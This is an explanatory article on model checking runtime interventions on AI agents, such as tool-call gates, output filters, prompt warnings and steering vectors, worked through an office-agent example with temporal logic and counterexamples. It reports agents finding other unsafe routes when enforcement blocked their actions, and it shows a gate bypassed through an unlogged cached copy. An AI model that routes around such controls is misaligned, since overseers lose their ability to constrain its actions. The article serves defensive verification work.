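# Model checking of runtime interventions on AI systems

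## Systems, runtime interventions and specifications

Model checking is an automatic method for checking whether a system can ever behave in a way its designers want to rule out. An engineer writes a finite model of the system and a formula describing acceptable behaviour. A program called a model checker then searches every behaviour of the model for one that breaks the formula. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is a step-by-step record of the failure. Engineers have used the method on chips, communication protocols and spacecraft software.

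A runtime intervention is a mechanism that changes what a system does while it runs. Developers of AI systems use many of them, such as a gate that stops an agent from making a payment or a filter that removes a phone number from an answer. Each is meant to prevent something, and its designers want to know whether it always succeeds. Model checking can in principle answer that question completely, but only for a finite model of the system, and a large neural network has no ready-made model of this kind.

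In the 1960s and 1970s, verifying a program meant writing a proof by hand, and a short program could need a long proof. Model checking grew out of this difficulty. Pnueli (1977) proposed using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, to describe programs that run indefinitely. In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, in the United States, showed that a computer could check temporal logic formulas by searching a finite graph. Queille and Joseph Sifakis, working independently in France, published essentially the same method in 1982. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, recall that the early reaction was mostly confusion and disinterest. The three shared the 2007 Turing Award for the work.

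### Agents and the places to intervene

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. An agent is a language model with a list of tools for actions such as reading a file or sending an email. When the generated text contains a tool call, a program executes it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

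Interventions attach to this loop at different points. A gate, which reinforcement learning researchers call a shield, sits between the agent and its tools and allows, blocks or replaces each call. It changes which action reaches the outside world but leaves the network's probabilities for that call unchanged. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a gate called Agent-C. Before a call executes, Agent-C checks whether the run so far, plus the proposed call, would still comply with a specification. If the specification requires a login first, a call that comes before the login fails the check. Most runtime safeguards for tool-using agents act at this boundary, according to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026).

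An output filter works on text instead of actions. It withholds or rewrites an answer before the user sees it, and it also leaves the network unchanged.

A warning in the prompt, by contrast, is a sentence that software adds to the network's input, for instance that the file just opened is confidential. It shifts the probabilities of everything that follows, which may make a bad action much rarer but does not make it impossible.

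The last kind of intervention edits activations, the numbers that the network computes between input and output. In the usual form, activation steering, the software adds a fixed vector to them. This also shifts the probabilities, but it adds no words to the text.

Verification depends heavily on whether the intervention works through the network. A gate with a fixed rule is an ordinary program, so an engineer can write down exactly what it does to each call. To do the same for a warning or a steering vector, the engineer would have to know how the network responds to it.

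In every case, verification should cover the intervened system, which consists of the original system, the intervention and the environment. A gate on the email tool may enforce its rule perfectly and still achieve little if the agent can also post to a public web page.

### An office agent

A small example will make the definitions concrete. An agent works in an office, and at each step it does one of four things: it reads a confidential record, asks the record's owner for approval, sends a message, or does other work. Once it has read the record, it may not send messages without the owner's approval. The rule is crude, since it covers a lunch invitation as much as a leak, but it is easy to state exactly. Three bits, all 0 at the start, hold everything about the past that matters to it:

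- *read* becomes 1 when the agent reads the record;
- *approved* becomes 1 when the owner grants a request for approval;
- *violation* becomes 1 when the agent sends a message while *read* is 1 and *approved* is 0.

Once a bit becomes 1, it stays 1, so a single forbidden message marks the rest of the run. The owner is part of the environment and may grant or ignore a request.

We now add a gate. Whenever the agent tries to send a message while *read* is 1 and *approved* is 0, the gate replaces the message with a request for approval. All other actions pass unchanged. The questions are then whether *violation* can still become 1 and whether messages still go out.

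### Transition systems and runs

The standard model for such questions is a transition system. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), the field's main textbook, defines it by a set of states, a set of action names, the possible steps between states, a set of starting states, a set of basic facts, and a labelling that lists the facts that hold in each state. Work in the tradition of Clarke and Emerson uses a version without action names, called a Kripke structure. For a traffic light, the state is the current colour and a step is a change of colour. For a computer program, the state consists of the values of all variables and the current position in the code.

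For the office agent, a state is a triple of bits in the order *read*, *approved*, *violation*. There are eight triples, and the starting state is (0,0,0). Reading the record is a step from (0,0,0) to (1,0,0), whose only label is "read". The states in this model contain little more than their labels, but a more detailed model could also include the whole text of the conversation in each state, with the same labels.

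In a plain transition system, a state may have several steps leading out of it, with no probabilities attached. Baier and Katoen call this nondeterminism, and one use they list is modelling an unpredictable environment, such as a person at a vending machine who may press either button. Here it covers both the owner's reply and the network's choice of action. If an engineer knows the probabilities and they depend only on the current state, adding them to the steps gives a Markov chain.

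A run is a sequence of states that begins in a starting state and follows the steps. If the agent reads the record, asks, receives approval at once and then sends a message, the run begins (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,0). Runs are infinite. If a system stops, the usual convention is to repeat its final state forever, so that the same definitions apply to systems that stop and systems that don't. A state is reachable if some run passes through it.

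### Formulas about runs

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The letters below are the ones Clarke and colleagues use.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next: p holds after one step | X approved: approval is in place after the coming step |
| G p | always: p holds now and at every later point | G not violation: the violation bit stays 0 |
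| F p | eventually: p holds now or at some later point | F approved: the owner approves sooner or later |
| p U q | until: q holds at some point, and p holds at every point before it | (not read) U approved: the record stays unread until the owner approves, and approval does come |
| A | on all runs from here | A G not violation: no run ever sets the violation bit |
| E | on some run from here | E F approved: there is at least one way for approval to come |

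"Eventually" (F) and "always" (G) are abbreviations. F q means "true until q", and G p means that "not p" never occurs. Operators also nest. For a traffic light, G F green means that the light is green infinitely often, and G (red → not X green) means that a red light never turns green in the next step. These operators describe only the order of events, so they can express that a car stops after the driver brakes, but not that it stops within three seconds, unless each step of the model stands for a fixed amount of time.

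Two temporal logics recur in the literature. Formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) describe a single run, and a system satisfies such a formula if every run from every starting state does. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes branching futures and puts A or E directly in front of each time operator, which lets it express possibilities. For example, the formula AG EF start means that the system can return to the start from any state it reaches. Clarke and colleagues point out that LTL has no equivalent for this formula. A third logic, PCTL, replaces A and E with bounds on probabilities.

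Logicians write M ⊨ f for "the model M satisfies the formula f". They call a structure in which a formula is true a model of that formula. Model checking gets its name from this usage, because the program checks whether the system is a model of the formula.

A system fails an LTL specification if at least one of its runs violates it, so a system can fail both a formula and its negation. For example, if one run reaches approval and another never does, the system satisfies neither F approved nor "not F approved". Failure alone does not establish how many runs violate the specification or how likely those runs are.

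### Safety and liveness

Pnueli had already reduced program correctness to two ideas, now called safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness. A property is the set of infinite runs that count as acceptable. It is a safety property if every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that makes the whole run acceptable. A finite record can therefore prove that a system has violated a safety property, but not a liveness property. For example, if the owner must eventually reply to a request, a thousand steps without a reply don't prove a violation, because the reply may still come later.

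The simplest safety properties are invariants, conditions that must hold in every reachable state. Some safety properties are not invariants, such as Baier and Katoen's example of a cash machine that may pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. Whether the customer entered the PIN first cannot be determined from a snapshot of the machine paying out, so checking the rule requires the history. The office rule also concerns the order of events. The bits *read* and *approved* store the relevant history in the state, and *violation* records a breach, so the rule becomes the invariant "not violation".

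Many useful requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "The record stays unread until the owner approves" requires that no one reads the record before approval (safety) and that approval eventually comes (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety part consists of all runs whose every finite beginning can be continued into a run in P. The liveness part consists of the runs in P and all runs outside the safety part, so the only runs in both parts are those in P. The liveness part is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued into a run in it. If a beginning has no continuation in P, all its continuations fall outside the safety part and therefore belong to the liveness part.

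The distinction between safety and liveness matters for interventions because a system that does nothing satisfies most safety properties of interest. A gate that blocks every message keeps the office agent's violation bit at 0 but makes the agent useless, so the specification also needs a liveness part. Proving that part usually requires extra assumptions. If the model lets the owner ignore requests, it includes a run in which the owner ignores them forever. An engineer who considers that run unrealistic has to exclude it explicitly with a fairness assumption.

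Agents can still fail to complete tasks safely and correctly when most of their unsafe actions are blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports an experiment with agents that carry out transactions. Enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single experiment, and the survey calls for independent replication. Still, a high rate of blocked actions is clearly a poor substitute for a specification of the whole run.

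### Model checking, testing and monitoring

Testing means running the actual system on chosen inputs and examining its outputs. Because it covers only some of the possible runs, it can show that errors exist but not that there are none.

An example from Baier and Katoen shows what testing can miss. Three programs run side by side and share a number x. One adds 1 if x is below 200, another subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 when x equals 200. x can reach −1, even though these conditions seem to keep it between 0 and 200. Suppose x is 200 and the subtracting program has just confirmed that x is above 0. If the resetting program sets x to 0 before the subtraction happens, the subtraction makes x −1. A test finds this error only if the steps happen to occur in that order, whereas a model checker tries every order. Model checking found five previously unknown errors in the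 control software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Testing missed a bug identical to one that model checking had found, and the bug froze software in flight, 96 million kilometres from Earth.

Monitoring, also called runtime verification, checks a run against a formula. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* describes it as a lightweight method that analyses a single execution and accepts limited coverage in return. According to Leucker (2023), model checking deals with infinite runs of systems whose inner workings are known, while monitoring deals with finite, growing runs and also handles black boxes. Because it doesn't require knowledge of a system's inner workings, monitoring suits language models. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis et al., 2026), for example, applies it offline to agents' tool calls. By Alpern and Schneider's definitions, though,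 a monitor can catch a safety violation when it occurs but can never conclude from the run so far that a liveness property has failed.

A gate like Agent-C is a monitor that can also act, and it checks the run in progress. Model checking such a gate takes place before deployment and covers all runs of a model of the intervened system. It does not cover differences between the model and the real system. Leucker warns that even a verified program may misbehave when it runs, because of a compiler bug or because its surroundings differ from what the engineers expected, and therefore recommends monitoring safety-critical systems continuously.

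## How a model checker decides whether the intervened system is correct

A model checker works on a graph in which every state of the intervened system is a node and every possible step is an arrow. Engineers usually describe the agent, the intervention and the environment separately, and the tool combines the descriptions into this graph. It then runs an algorithm that depends on the formula. A single search of the graph is enough to check an invariant, such as the office agent's "not violation". CTL, LTL and probabilistic formulas need more work, most of which is also graph search.

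### Combining the agent, the gate and the office

In the model, the agent has a single state, in which it may propose any of its four actions. The model does not specify which action the network would choose. The gate keeps its own record of whether the agent has read the confidential file and whether the owner has approved, so it has four states. The office, which includes the owner, holds the bits *read*, *approved* and *violation*, so it has eight states.

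The combined system is called the product. Grumberg and Long define it in *Model Checking and Modular Verification* for two components without action names. A state of the product is a pair of component states that agree on every basic fact the components share, and a step of the product is a joint step of both. If the components have action names, they must also agree on the action. The gate and the office form 4 × 8 = 32 pairs. Both keep track of *read* and *approved*, so the product has only 8 states, the pairs in which the gate's record matches the office. These are the eight triples from the office example, since the agent has only one state and adds no more.

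In another kind of product, only one component moves at a time. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla use this kind of product in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* to model two programs that compete for a shared resource, since such programs run at their own speeds. It would be wrong for a gate, because the model would then contain runs in which the email tool sent a message before the gate had examined it. One step in the office model therefore covers the agent's proposal, the gate's decision, the action itself and the owner's reply.

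The table lists the steps out of the four states in which no violation has occurred. "Other work" never changes a bit, so it has no column.

| State (*read*, *approved*, *violation*) | Read | Ask | Send, no gate | Send, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (1,0,0) | (0,1,0) or no change | no change | no change |
| (1,0,0) | no change | (1,1,0) or no change | **(1,0,1)** | (1,1,0) or no change |
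| (0,1,0) | (1,1,0) | no change | no change | no change |
| (1,1,0) | no change | no change | no change | no change |

The gate changes only state (1,0,0), where it removes the arrow to (1,0,1) and redirects the attempted message to the states that a request for approval can lead to. The graph already had arrows to those states, because the agent could have asked for approval unprompted. The gated system is therefore the ungated system without the arrow to (1,0,1), and every run of the gated system is also a run of the ungated one. Any LTL formula that the ungated system satisfies therefore still holds in the gated system.

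Other gates don't have this property. If a gate replaced the message with an alert to an administrator, and the agent could not send such alerts itself, the gate would add new arrows. The engineer would then have to check the old requirements again. If a gate blocks an action and puts nothing in its place, the engineer should model the blocked action as a step back to the same state. Deleting the arrow instead could leave a state with no successor, and the definition that Clarke and colleagues use requires every state to have at least one.

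### Searching for a violation

To check an invariant, the model checker looks for a reachable state that breaks it. It keeps a list of the states it has found and a queue of those it has yet to explore. Both start with only the starting states. The checker repeatedly takes a state from the front of the queue, computes all its successors, and adds any new ones to the list and to the back of the queue. For each new state, it stores the state and action that led there. The search ends when the checker finds a state that breaks the invariant or when the queue is empty.

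| System | State explored | New states found | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | (0,0,0) | (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | (1,0,0), (0,1,0) |
| No gate | (1,0,0) | (1,1,0), **(1,0,1)** | violation found, search stops |
| With gate | (0,0,0) | (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | (1,0,0), (0,1,0) |
| With gate | (1,0,0) | (1,1,0) | (0,1,0), (1,1,0) |
| With gate | (0,1,0) | none | (1,1,0) |
| With gate | (1,1,0) | none | empty, search ends |

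Without the gate, the search has reached five states when it finds the violation. It stops before it gets to a sixth, (1,1,1), which is reachable because the owner may grant approval after the forbidden message has gone out. The stored links lead back from (1,0,1) through "send" to (1,0,0), and from there through "read" to the start, so the counterexample is "read, send". No counterexample is shorter, because the search uses a queue and so explores all states one step from the start before any state two steps away.

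With the gate, the search reaches four states and then runs out of new ones. None of the four has *violation* set to 1, so the gated system satisfies the invariant.

The search explores each state at most once and follows each arrow at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of states plus the number of arrows. It also doesn't need to build the unreachable part of the graph. As Gordon explains in a lecture, leaving that part out removes no runs, because every run from a starting state stays among the reachable states.

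*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this kind of exploration on a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A small version, with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, has 90 states, and the full game has about 22,500. The modeller must keep the number of states finite, because a counter without an upper limit would make the exploration run forever. The paper's software therefore stops exploring at a size the user can set. A model of the office agent would have the same problem if its state included an ever-growing transcript.

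The *violation* bit is a simple case of a more general way to check rules about the order of events. An engineer can write an automaton that follows the run and enters an error state as soon as a forbidden sequence is complete. The model checker adds this automaton to the product and checks whether any run reaches the error state. This works for every safety property whose forbidden prefixes a finite automaton can recognise.

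### Labelling states with CTL formulas

A search for bad states cannot check a formula such as AG EF approved, which requires that approval remain possible from every state the system can reach, even if it never comes. In their 1986 paper, Clarke and colleagues gave an algorithm that handles every CTL formula. It breaks the formula into subformulas and, starting with the shortest, labels the states in which each one is true. When it reaches a longer subformula, the labels for its parts are already in place. The system satisfies the whole formula if every starting state is labeled with it.

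For "and" and "not", the model checker looks only at a state's existing labels. For EX p, which means "p holds after some next step", it looks at the labels of the state's successors. The remaining operators reduce to two cases, "some run until" and "some run always".

E[p U q] is true in a state if some run from there reaches a q-state and passes only through p-states before that. The algorithm first labels all q-states. It then works backwards in rounds, labelling every p-state that has an arrow into a labelled state, and stops when a round adds no labels. The labelled states then form a fixed point, which is a set that another round would leave unchanged, and it is the smallest fixed point that contains all the q-states.

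EG p is true in a state if some run from there stays in p-states forever. To find these states, the algorithm starts with all p-states and repeatedly removes any state that has no arrow into the remaining set. The states that remain when no more can be removed form the largest fixed point. For "until", the algorithm adds states instead, because a state satisfies "until" only if there is a finite path to a q-state, and the algorithm can add states as it finds such paths. "Always" has no final moment at which it comes true, so the algorithm keeps a state unless it can rule it out.

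A traffic light that changes from green to yellow to red and back to green illustrates the removal. To find the states that satisfy EG not green, the algorithm starts with yellow and red. It removes red because the only arrow from red leads to green. It then removes yellow because the only arrow from yellow leads to red, which is no longer in the set. No states are left, so EG not green is false in every state. Since AF p means the same as "not EG not p", AF green is true in every state, which means that every run eventually reaches green.

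Katoen's lecture *CTL model checking* describes a faster method than removing states round by round, which can be slow on a large graph. The algorithm deletes every state where p is false, then looks for groups of remaining states in which each state can reach every state in the group, including itself, by following one or more arrows. A run can circle within such a group forever. The algorithm then searches backwards from these groups to find all other states from which a run can reach a group while p stays true. This misses no run along which p is always true, because a run that stays forever in a finite set of states must eventually circle in one of these groups.

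To check AG EF approved on the gated office agent, the model checker first labels the states where EF approved holds. The states with approval, (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), satisfy it immediately. The states (0,0,0) and (1,0,0) also satisfy it, because the owner may grant a request, which gives each of them an arrow to a state with approval. These are all the reachable states. AG p means that no run reaches a state where p is false, so AG EF approved holds.

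AF approved, by contrast, is false at the start. The states without approval are (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), and each has an arrow back to itself. The agent can do other work forever, or the owner can ignore every request.

The system here has a single starting state, so if a CTL formula is false, its negation is true. Katoen warns that this doesn't hold for systems with several starting states, because one may satisfy the formula while another doesn't.

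The algorithm's running time is proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model, where size means states plus arrows. Rewritten for the algorithm, AG EF approved becomes "not E[true U not E[true U approved]]", which contains seven operators and operands. The gated office agent has 4 reachable states and 8 arrows, so the bound is 7 × 12 = 84 basic operations, up to a constant factor. Clarke and colleagues could check models with several hundred states in seconds and expected the method to be useful for up to a few thousand. NuSMV, a widely used free tool, checks CTL formulas and can represent large sets of states symbolically instead of listing them one at a time.

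Their algorithm also handles fairness assumptions. CTL cannot express "q eventually holds on every fair run", so the engineer supplies sets of states separately, and A and E then range only over runs that visit each set infinitely often. For the office agent, the engineer could add a bit that is 1 while a request is unanswered and require it to be 0 infinitely often. This rules out runs in which the owner leaves a request unanswered forever. To find fair runs, the algorithm looks for groups of states that can all reach one another and include at least one state from each set. The running time still grows at the same rate with the size of the model and the formula.

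### Checking LTL with automata

LTL formulas describe whole runs, so a model checker can't evaluate them by labelling states one subformula at a time. For instance, whether "eventually always p" holds depends on which run the system follows from a state. The usual method is to search for a single run that violates the formula. *LTL Model Checking* (Tripakis, 2019) describes the first steps, which are to negate the formula, build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the negation, and form the product of this automaton with the system. Any run the product accepts violates the specification, and if it accepts none, the system is correct.

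The automaton is usually a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite sequences. As in an ordinary finite automaton, some states are marked as accepting. It accepts a sequence if it can read the sequence in a way that passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

Take the requirement that whenever the agent has read the record, approval eventually follows: G(read → F approved). The negation is that at some point the agent has read the record and approval is absent from then on. A Büchi automaton for the negation needs two states:

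- In *wait*, it can read anything and stay. If the current system state has *read* = 1 and *approved* = 0, it may also move to *stuck*.
- In *stuck*, which is accepting, it can continue only while *approved* is 0.

A state of the product pairs a system state with an automaton state. For the gated office agent there are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs, and 6 of them are reachable from (0,0,0) with *wait*. One of these, (1,0,0) with *stuck*, is accepting and has an arrow back to itself, so the product can pass through an accepting state forever and the requirement fails. The counterexample starts with "read" and then repeats a step such as "other work" forever. The same loop covers a run in which the agent tries to send a message at every step and the gate turns each attempt into a request that the owner ignores. Whether an engineer should count that as a fault of the gate depends on the specification.

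The model checker only needs to look for loops because the product is finite. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often must visit at least one of them twice, and the part of the run between those visits is a loop. Conversely, any reachable loop through an accepting state gives a run that the automaton accepts. One common algorithm uses two nested searches, where the outer search finds accepting states and the inner one looks for a path from each one back to itself. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) presents SPIN as a verification system for models of distributed software. SPIN uses the automaton method for LTL and has found design errors in code for controlling telephone exchanges.

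The model checker negates the formula before building an automaton because negation adds only one symbol to the formula. If it built an automaton for the original formula instead, checking that the automaton accepts every run of the system would require a second automaton that accepts exactly the runs the first one rejects. Constructing that second automaton from a Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger.

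The time for the complete check grows linearly with the size of the system but exponentially with the length of the formula. The exponential growth comes from the automaton, whose states have to record which subformulas the rest of the run must still satisfy. There are up to 2ⁿ combinations of *n* subformulas, or about a million for 20 subformulas. Clarke and colleagues gave this kind of growth as their reason for not using a linear-time logic. The objection is weaker in practice because specifications are usually short and many formulas lead to small automata, such as the two-state automaton for the requirement on the office agent.

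### Computing probabilities

A warning in the prompt or a steering vector only changes how likely a violation is. A yes-or-no search is of little use for these interventions because it would report a counterexample however rare the violation was. If the engineer knows the probability of each step, the model becomes a Markov chain, and a PCTL formula can limit the probability of a violation. For example, P≤0.05 [F violation] requires that the chance of ever reaching a violation is at most 5%.

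Suppose the office agent has read the record and doesn't yet have approval. The following probabilities are invented for illustration. At each step the agent obtains approval with probability 0.08, sends a forbidden message with probability 0.02, and otherwise remains where it is. The chain has three states: *exposed*, *approved* and *violation*. Let x be the chance of eventually reaching *violation* from each of them:

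- x(violation) = 1, since the violation has already happened.
- x(approved) = 0, since messages are now allowed.
- x(exposed) = 0.90 · x(exposed) + 0.08 · x(approved) + 0.02 · x(violation).

Substituting the two known values into the last equation gives x(exposed) = 0.90 · x(exposed) + 0.02, so x(exposed) = 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. A risk of 2% per step adds up to a 20% chance of a violation over the whole run, so the system fails because it exceeds the 5% limit.

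Suppose a warning in the prompt cuts the chance of a forbidden message to 0.005 per step and leaves the chance of approval at 0.08. The agent then stays exposed with probability 0.915 at each step, and the total risk is 0.005 / 0.085, or about 5.9%, which is still just above the limit. The warning cuts the chance of a forbidden message at each step by a factor of four, but it cuts the total risk by a factor of only 3.4 because the agent now spends longer in the exposed state.

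A larger chain has one such equation for each state. The chance of a violation from that state is the average of the chances from its successors, weighted by the probabilities of the steps. Before solving the equations, the model checker uses graph search to find the states from which no path leads to a violation, and sets their chance to 0. Skipping this search can produce wrong answers. For example, if a gate blocks every forbidden message and the owner never replies, the equation for *exposed* is x = x, which any number satisfies, although the correct answer is 0.

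PCTL formulas can also limit the number of steps. The model checker then calculates the probability for a limit of zero steps and raises the limit one step at a time. In the example without the warning, the chance of a violation within ten steps is about 13%. *Stochastic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2007) surveys the methods for Markov chains, including chains in which steps can happen at any moment instead of at fixed intervals.

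An engineer often knows only some of the probabilities. The owner's replies may be predictable from past records while the network's choices are not. A Markov decision process models this situation. In each state something chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next states. A policy is a rule that fixes these choices. As Volk and colleagues explain, a standard query is whether a probability stays within a limit under every policy. The model checker computes the worst case by taking the maximum over all available actions in each equation.

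For the office agent without a gate, the highest chance of a violation is 1, because some policy reads the record and immediately sends a message. The gate lowers this to 0. A figure between 0 and 1, such as the 5.9% above, requires numbers for the network's own behaviour.

Two free tools, PRISM and Storm, do most of these calculations in the research literature. PRISM has its own modelling language and analyses many kinds of probabilistic model. Storm accepts models in several languages and lets users exchange its solvers (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*). Both also do some non-probabilistic work. For example, version 4.11 of PRISM, from October 2026, added counterexamples for formulas of the form AG p to the engine that stores states individually.

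### What a positive verdict covers

The search of the gated office agent explored four states, but its verdict applies to runs of any length, by induction. The four states include the starting state, every arrow from one of them leads to one of the four, and none of them is a violation. A run therefore starts in this set and never leaves it, so it never reaches a violation. These conditions can be checked by hand, since there are only 8 arrows. For large models, a separate, simpler program can confirm the verdict by checking the same conditions on the set of reachable states.

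The verdict also covers every order in which the agent might choose its four actions and every pattern of replies from the owner.

All of this concerns the office model, which has no message content, no second agent and no way to reach the record except the "read" action. The most consequential simplification is that the product keeps only the pairs in which the gate's record agrees with the office. The model therefore assumes that the gate's record of whether the agent has read the file is always correct.

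Suppose there is a cached copy of the record, and opening it doesn't update the gate. To model this, the engineer gives the agent a fifth action, "open copy", and gives the gate its own bit, *logged*, which may now differ from *read*. Opening the copy sets *read* to 1 but leaves *logged* at 0. When the agent then tries to send a message, the gate checks *logged* and lets the message through. A new search returns the counterexample "open copy, send", which is as short as the one for the system with no gate. The logging needs repair, while the gate's rule can stay the same. Once every route to the record sets *logged*, the engineer can run the search again on the corrected model.

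## What the specification of an intervention has to say

The search in the office example proved that the gated agent never sets the *violation* bit, but a gate that blocks every message would pass the same check. Making a gate stricter only removes runs, and removing runs cannot break a safety property, as Schneider pointed out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The specification therefore also has to cover what the gate must allow and what must happen after it intervenes.

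### Rules that a gate can enforce

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and halt it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has access only to the run so far, so it cannot allow a violation on the grounds that a later step might correct it. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. It can therefore enforce only safety properties. One of Schneider's examples, a two-state automaton that forbids sending messages once the program has read a file, is almost the office rule. A halting monitor cannot enforce the rule that nobody waits forever for a resource, because that rule is not a safety property. The rule becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum waiting time.

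*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes gates as machines that edit a stream of actions. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all of these. The office gate is an edit automaton, since it drops the message and adds a request for approval.

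A gate that can add actions can enforce some rules that a halting monitor cannot. Suppose the agent must eventually log every reading of the record. A missing entry may still come later, so the monitor never has grounds to halt the agent. The gate can add the entry itself after each reading.

All this assumes that the gate can observe and prevent every relevant action. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's setting by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. For example, the office gate can observe that the owner has not replied, but it cannot make the owner reply. A rule that the owner must reply within ten steps is a safety property, yet no gate on the agent can enforce it.

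### Soundness, transparency and progress

Ligatti and colleagues set two requirements for a gate. Soundness means that everything the gate outputs obeys the rule. Transparency means that the gate preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. They call enforcement that guarantees only soundness "conservative" and note that a conservative gate may output nothing.

How strict transparency is depends on which runs count as the same. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement precise if the gate forwards each action of an allowed run before it processes the next. Effective enforcement allows differences that don't matter, such as closing a file twice instead of once. The agent might have written the log entry itself, so the logging gate is transparent only in this looser sense, and only if duplicate entries do no harm. Most tool calls need precise enforcement because the agent waits for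 the result of one call before choosing the next.

Neither requirement covers what happens after the gate has changed a run. A gate could silently drop a forbidden message and leave the agent waiting for an answer that cannot come. The third requirement, progress, is that the system does not get stuck with the gate in place. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) uses close counterparts of all three requirements for shields: correctness, no unnecessary deviation, and guaranteed recovery, which means that the shield hands control back to the system after a finite time.

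For the office agent, progress means that every message the agent tries to send eventually goes out. The three requirements are independent, as a few possible gates show:

| Gate | Sound | Transparent | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets everything through | no | yes | yes |
| Blocks every message | yes | no | no |
| Silently drops forbidden messages | yes | yes | no |
| Holds a forbidden message, asks the owner, and sends it after approval | yes | yes | only if the owner eventually approves |

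### Comparing runs with and without the gate

Soundness can be judged from one run at a time, but judging transparency also requires knowing what would have happened without the gate. A run of the gated agent in which no message goes out is fine if the agent never tried to send one, but faulty if the gate blocked a permitted message.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's runs belongs to it. Secure information flow is the standard example. One can tell whether a secret influences a program's output only by comparing runs with different secrets.

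If every violation can be seen by comparing two finite runs, a model checker can find one by searching a product of two copies of the system. To check transparency, one copy of the office agent has the gate and the other does not. Both receive the same proposed actions and the same replies from the owner. An extra bit, *differ*, becomes 1 when the two copies carry out different actions. The gate is transparent if *differ* is 1 only in states where the ungated copy has already broken the rule.

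The search starts with both copies in (0,0,0). As long as the ungated copy obeys the rule, the copies move together through the four pairs in which their states match. They differ only after the agent tries to send a message in (1,0,0). The ungated copy then moves to (1,0,1), which is a violation, while the gated copy moves to (1,0,0) or (1,1,0), depending on the owner. The search can stop there, because a transparent gate may change a run that violates the rule. The office gate changes no allowed run, so it is transparent.

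A stricter gate blocks all messages after the agent has read the record, even with approval. For this gate, the search returns the counterexample "read, ask, send", in which the owner grants the request. The ungated copy sends a permitted message that the gate blocks in the other copy.

The method makes the model larger, because two copies with 8 states each form up to 64 pairs. With a gate, the model can record both the proposed and the executed action in a single run, because the gate receives the agent's proposal before acting on it. A simple monitor can then compare the two actions without a second copy. With a steering vector or a warning in the prompt, the network never produces the action it would have chosen otherwise, so the comparison needs two copies that include the network and use the same random numbers for picking tokens.

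### Progress and fairness

To check progress, suppose the gate now holds a forbidden message instead of discarding it, requests approval from the owner, and sends the message as soon as approval comes. A fourth bit, *waiting*, is 1 while the gate holds a message. The gated system now has five reachable states: the four earlier states with *waiting* at 0, and (1,0,0,1), in which the agent has read the record, the owner has not given approval, and the gate is holding a message.

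The formula for progress, G(waiting → F not waiting), fails. The model checker returns a run that begins with "read, send" and then repeats "other work" forever in state (1,0,0,1), while the owner never replies.

No change to the gate's code can make the owner reply, so the engineer may add a fairness assumption that the owner eventually grants every request from the gate. This assumption excludes runs that stay in the loop at (1,0,0,1) forever. Every remaining run that enters (1,0,0,1) goes on to (1,1,0,0), where the message has been sent, and the formula holds.

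The assumption must concern only the owner. Assuming instead that no message waits forever would also remove the loop, but it would hide any fault in the gate that leaves a message waiting forever. Suppose a programming error makes the gate keep the message even after approval, so that the system can remain in (1,1,0,1) forever. Such a run satisfies the assumption about the owner, so the model checker still reports it. The assumption about messages would exclude the run, and the faulty gate would pass.

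Owners sometimes refuse, which leaves the message stuck even if they reply promptly. A better specification would require that the gate eventually either sends the message or returns it to the agent with an explanation. If the gate also returns any message after ten steps without a reply, the engineer doesn't have to assume anything about the owner, and progress becomes a safety property, as with Schneider's maximum waiting time. Bloem and colleagues construct shields with such a bound on recovery. *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems*, a project at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, develops interventions that guide a learned system to eventually reach its goals.

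### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

The gate that silently drops forbidden messages passes the progress check without any fairness assumption. It never holds a message, so *waiting* is always 0. This makes G(waiting → F not waiting) vacuously true in every run, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.

Vacuous truth often points to a mistake in the model. If the engineer forgets to include the "read" action, the office agent satisfies "not violation" with any gate, or with no gate at all. A fairness assumption that no run can meet has the same effect, because no runs are left to check.

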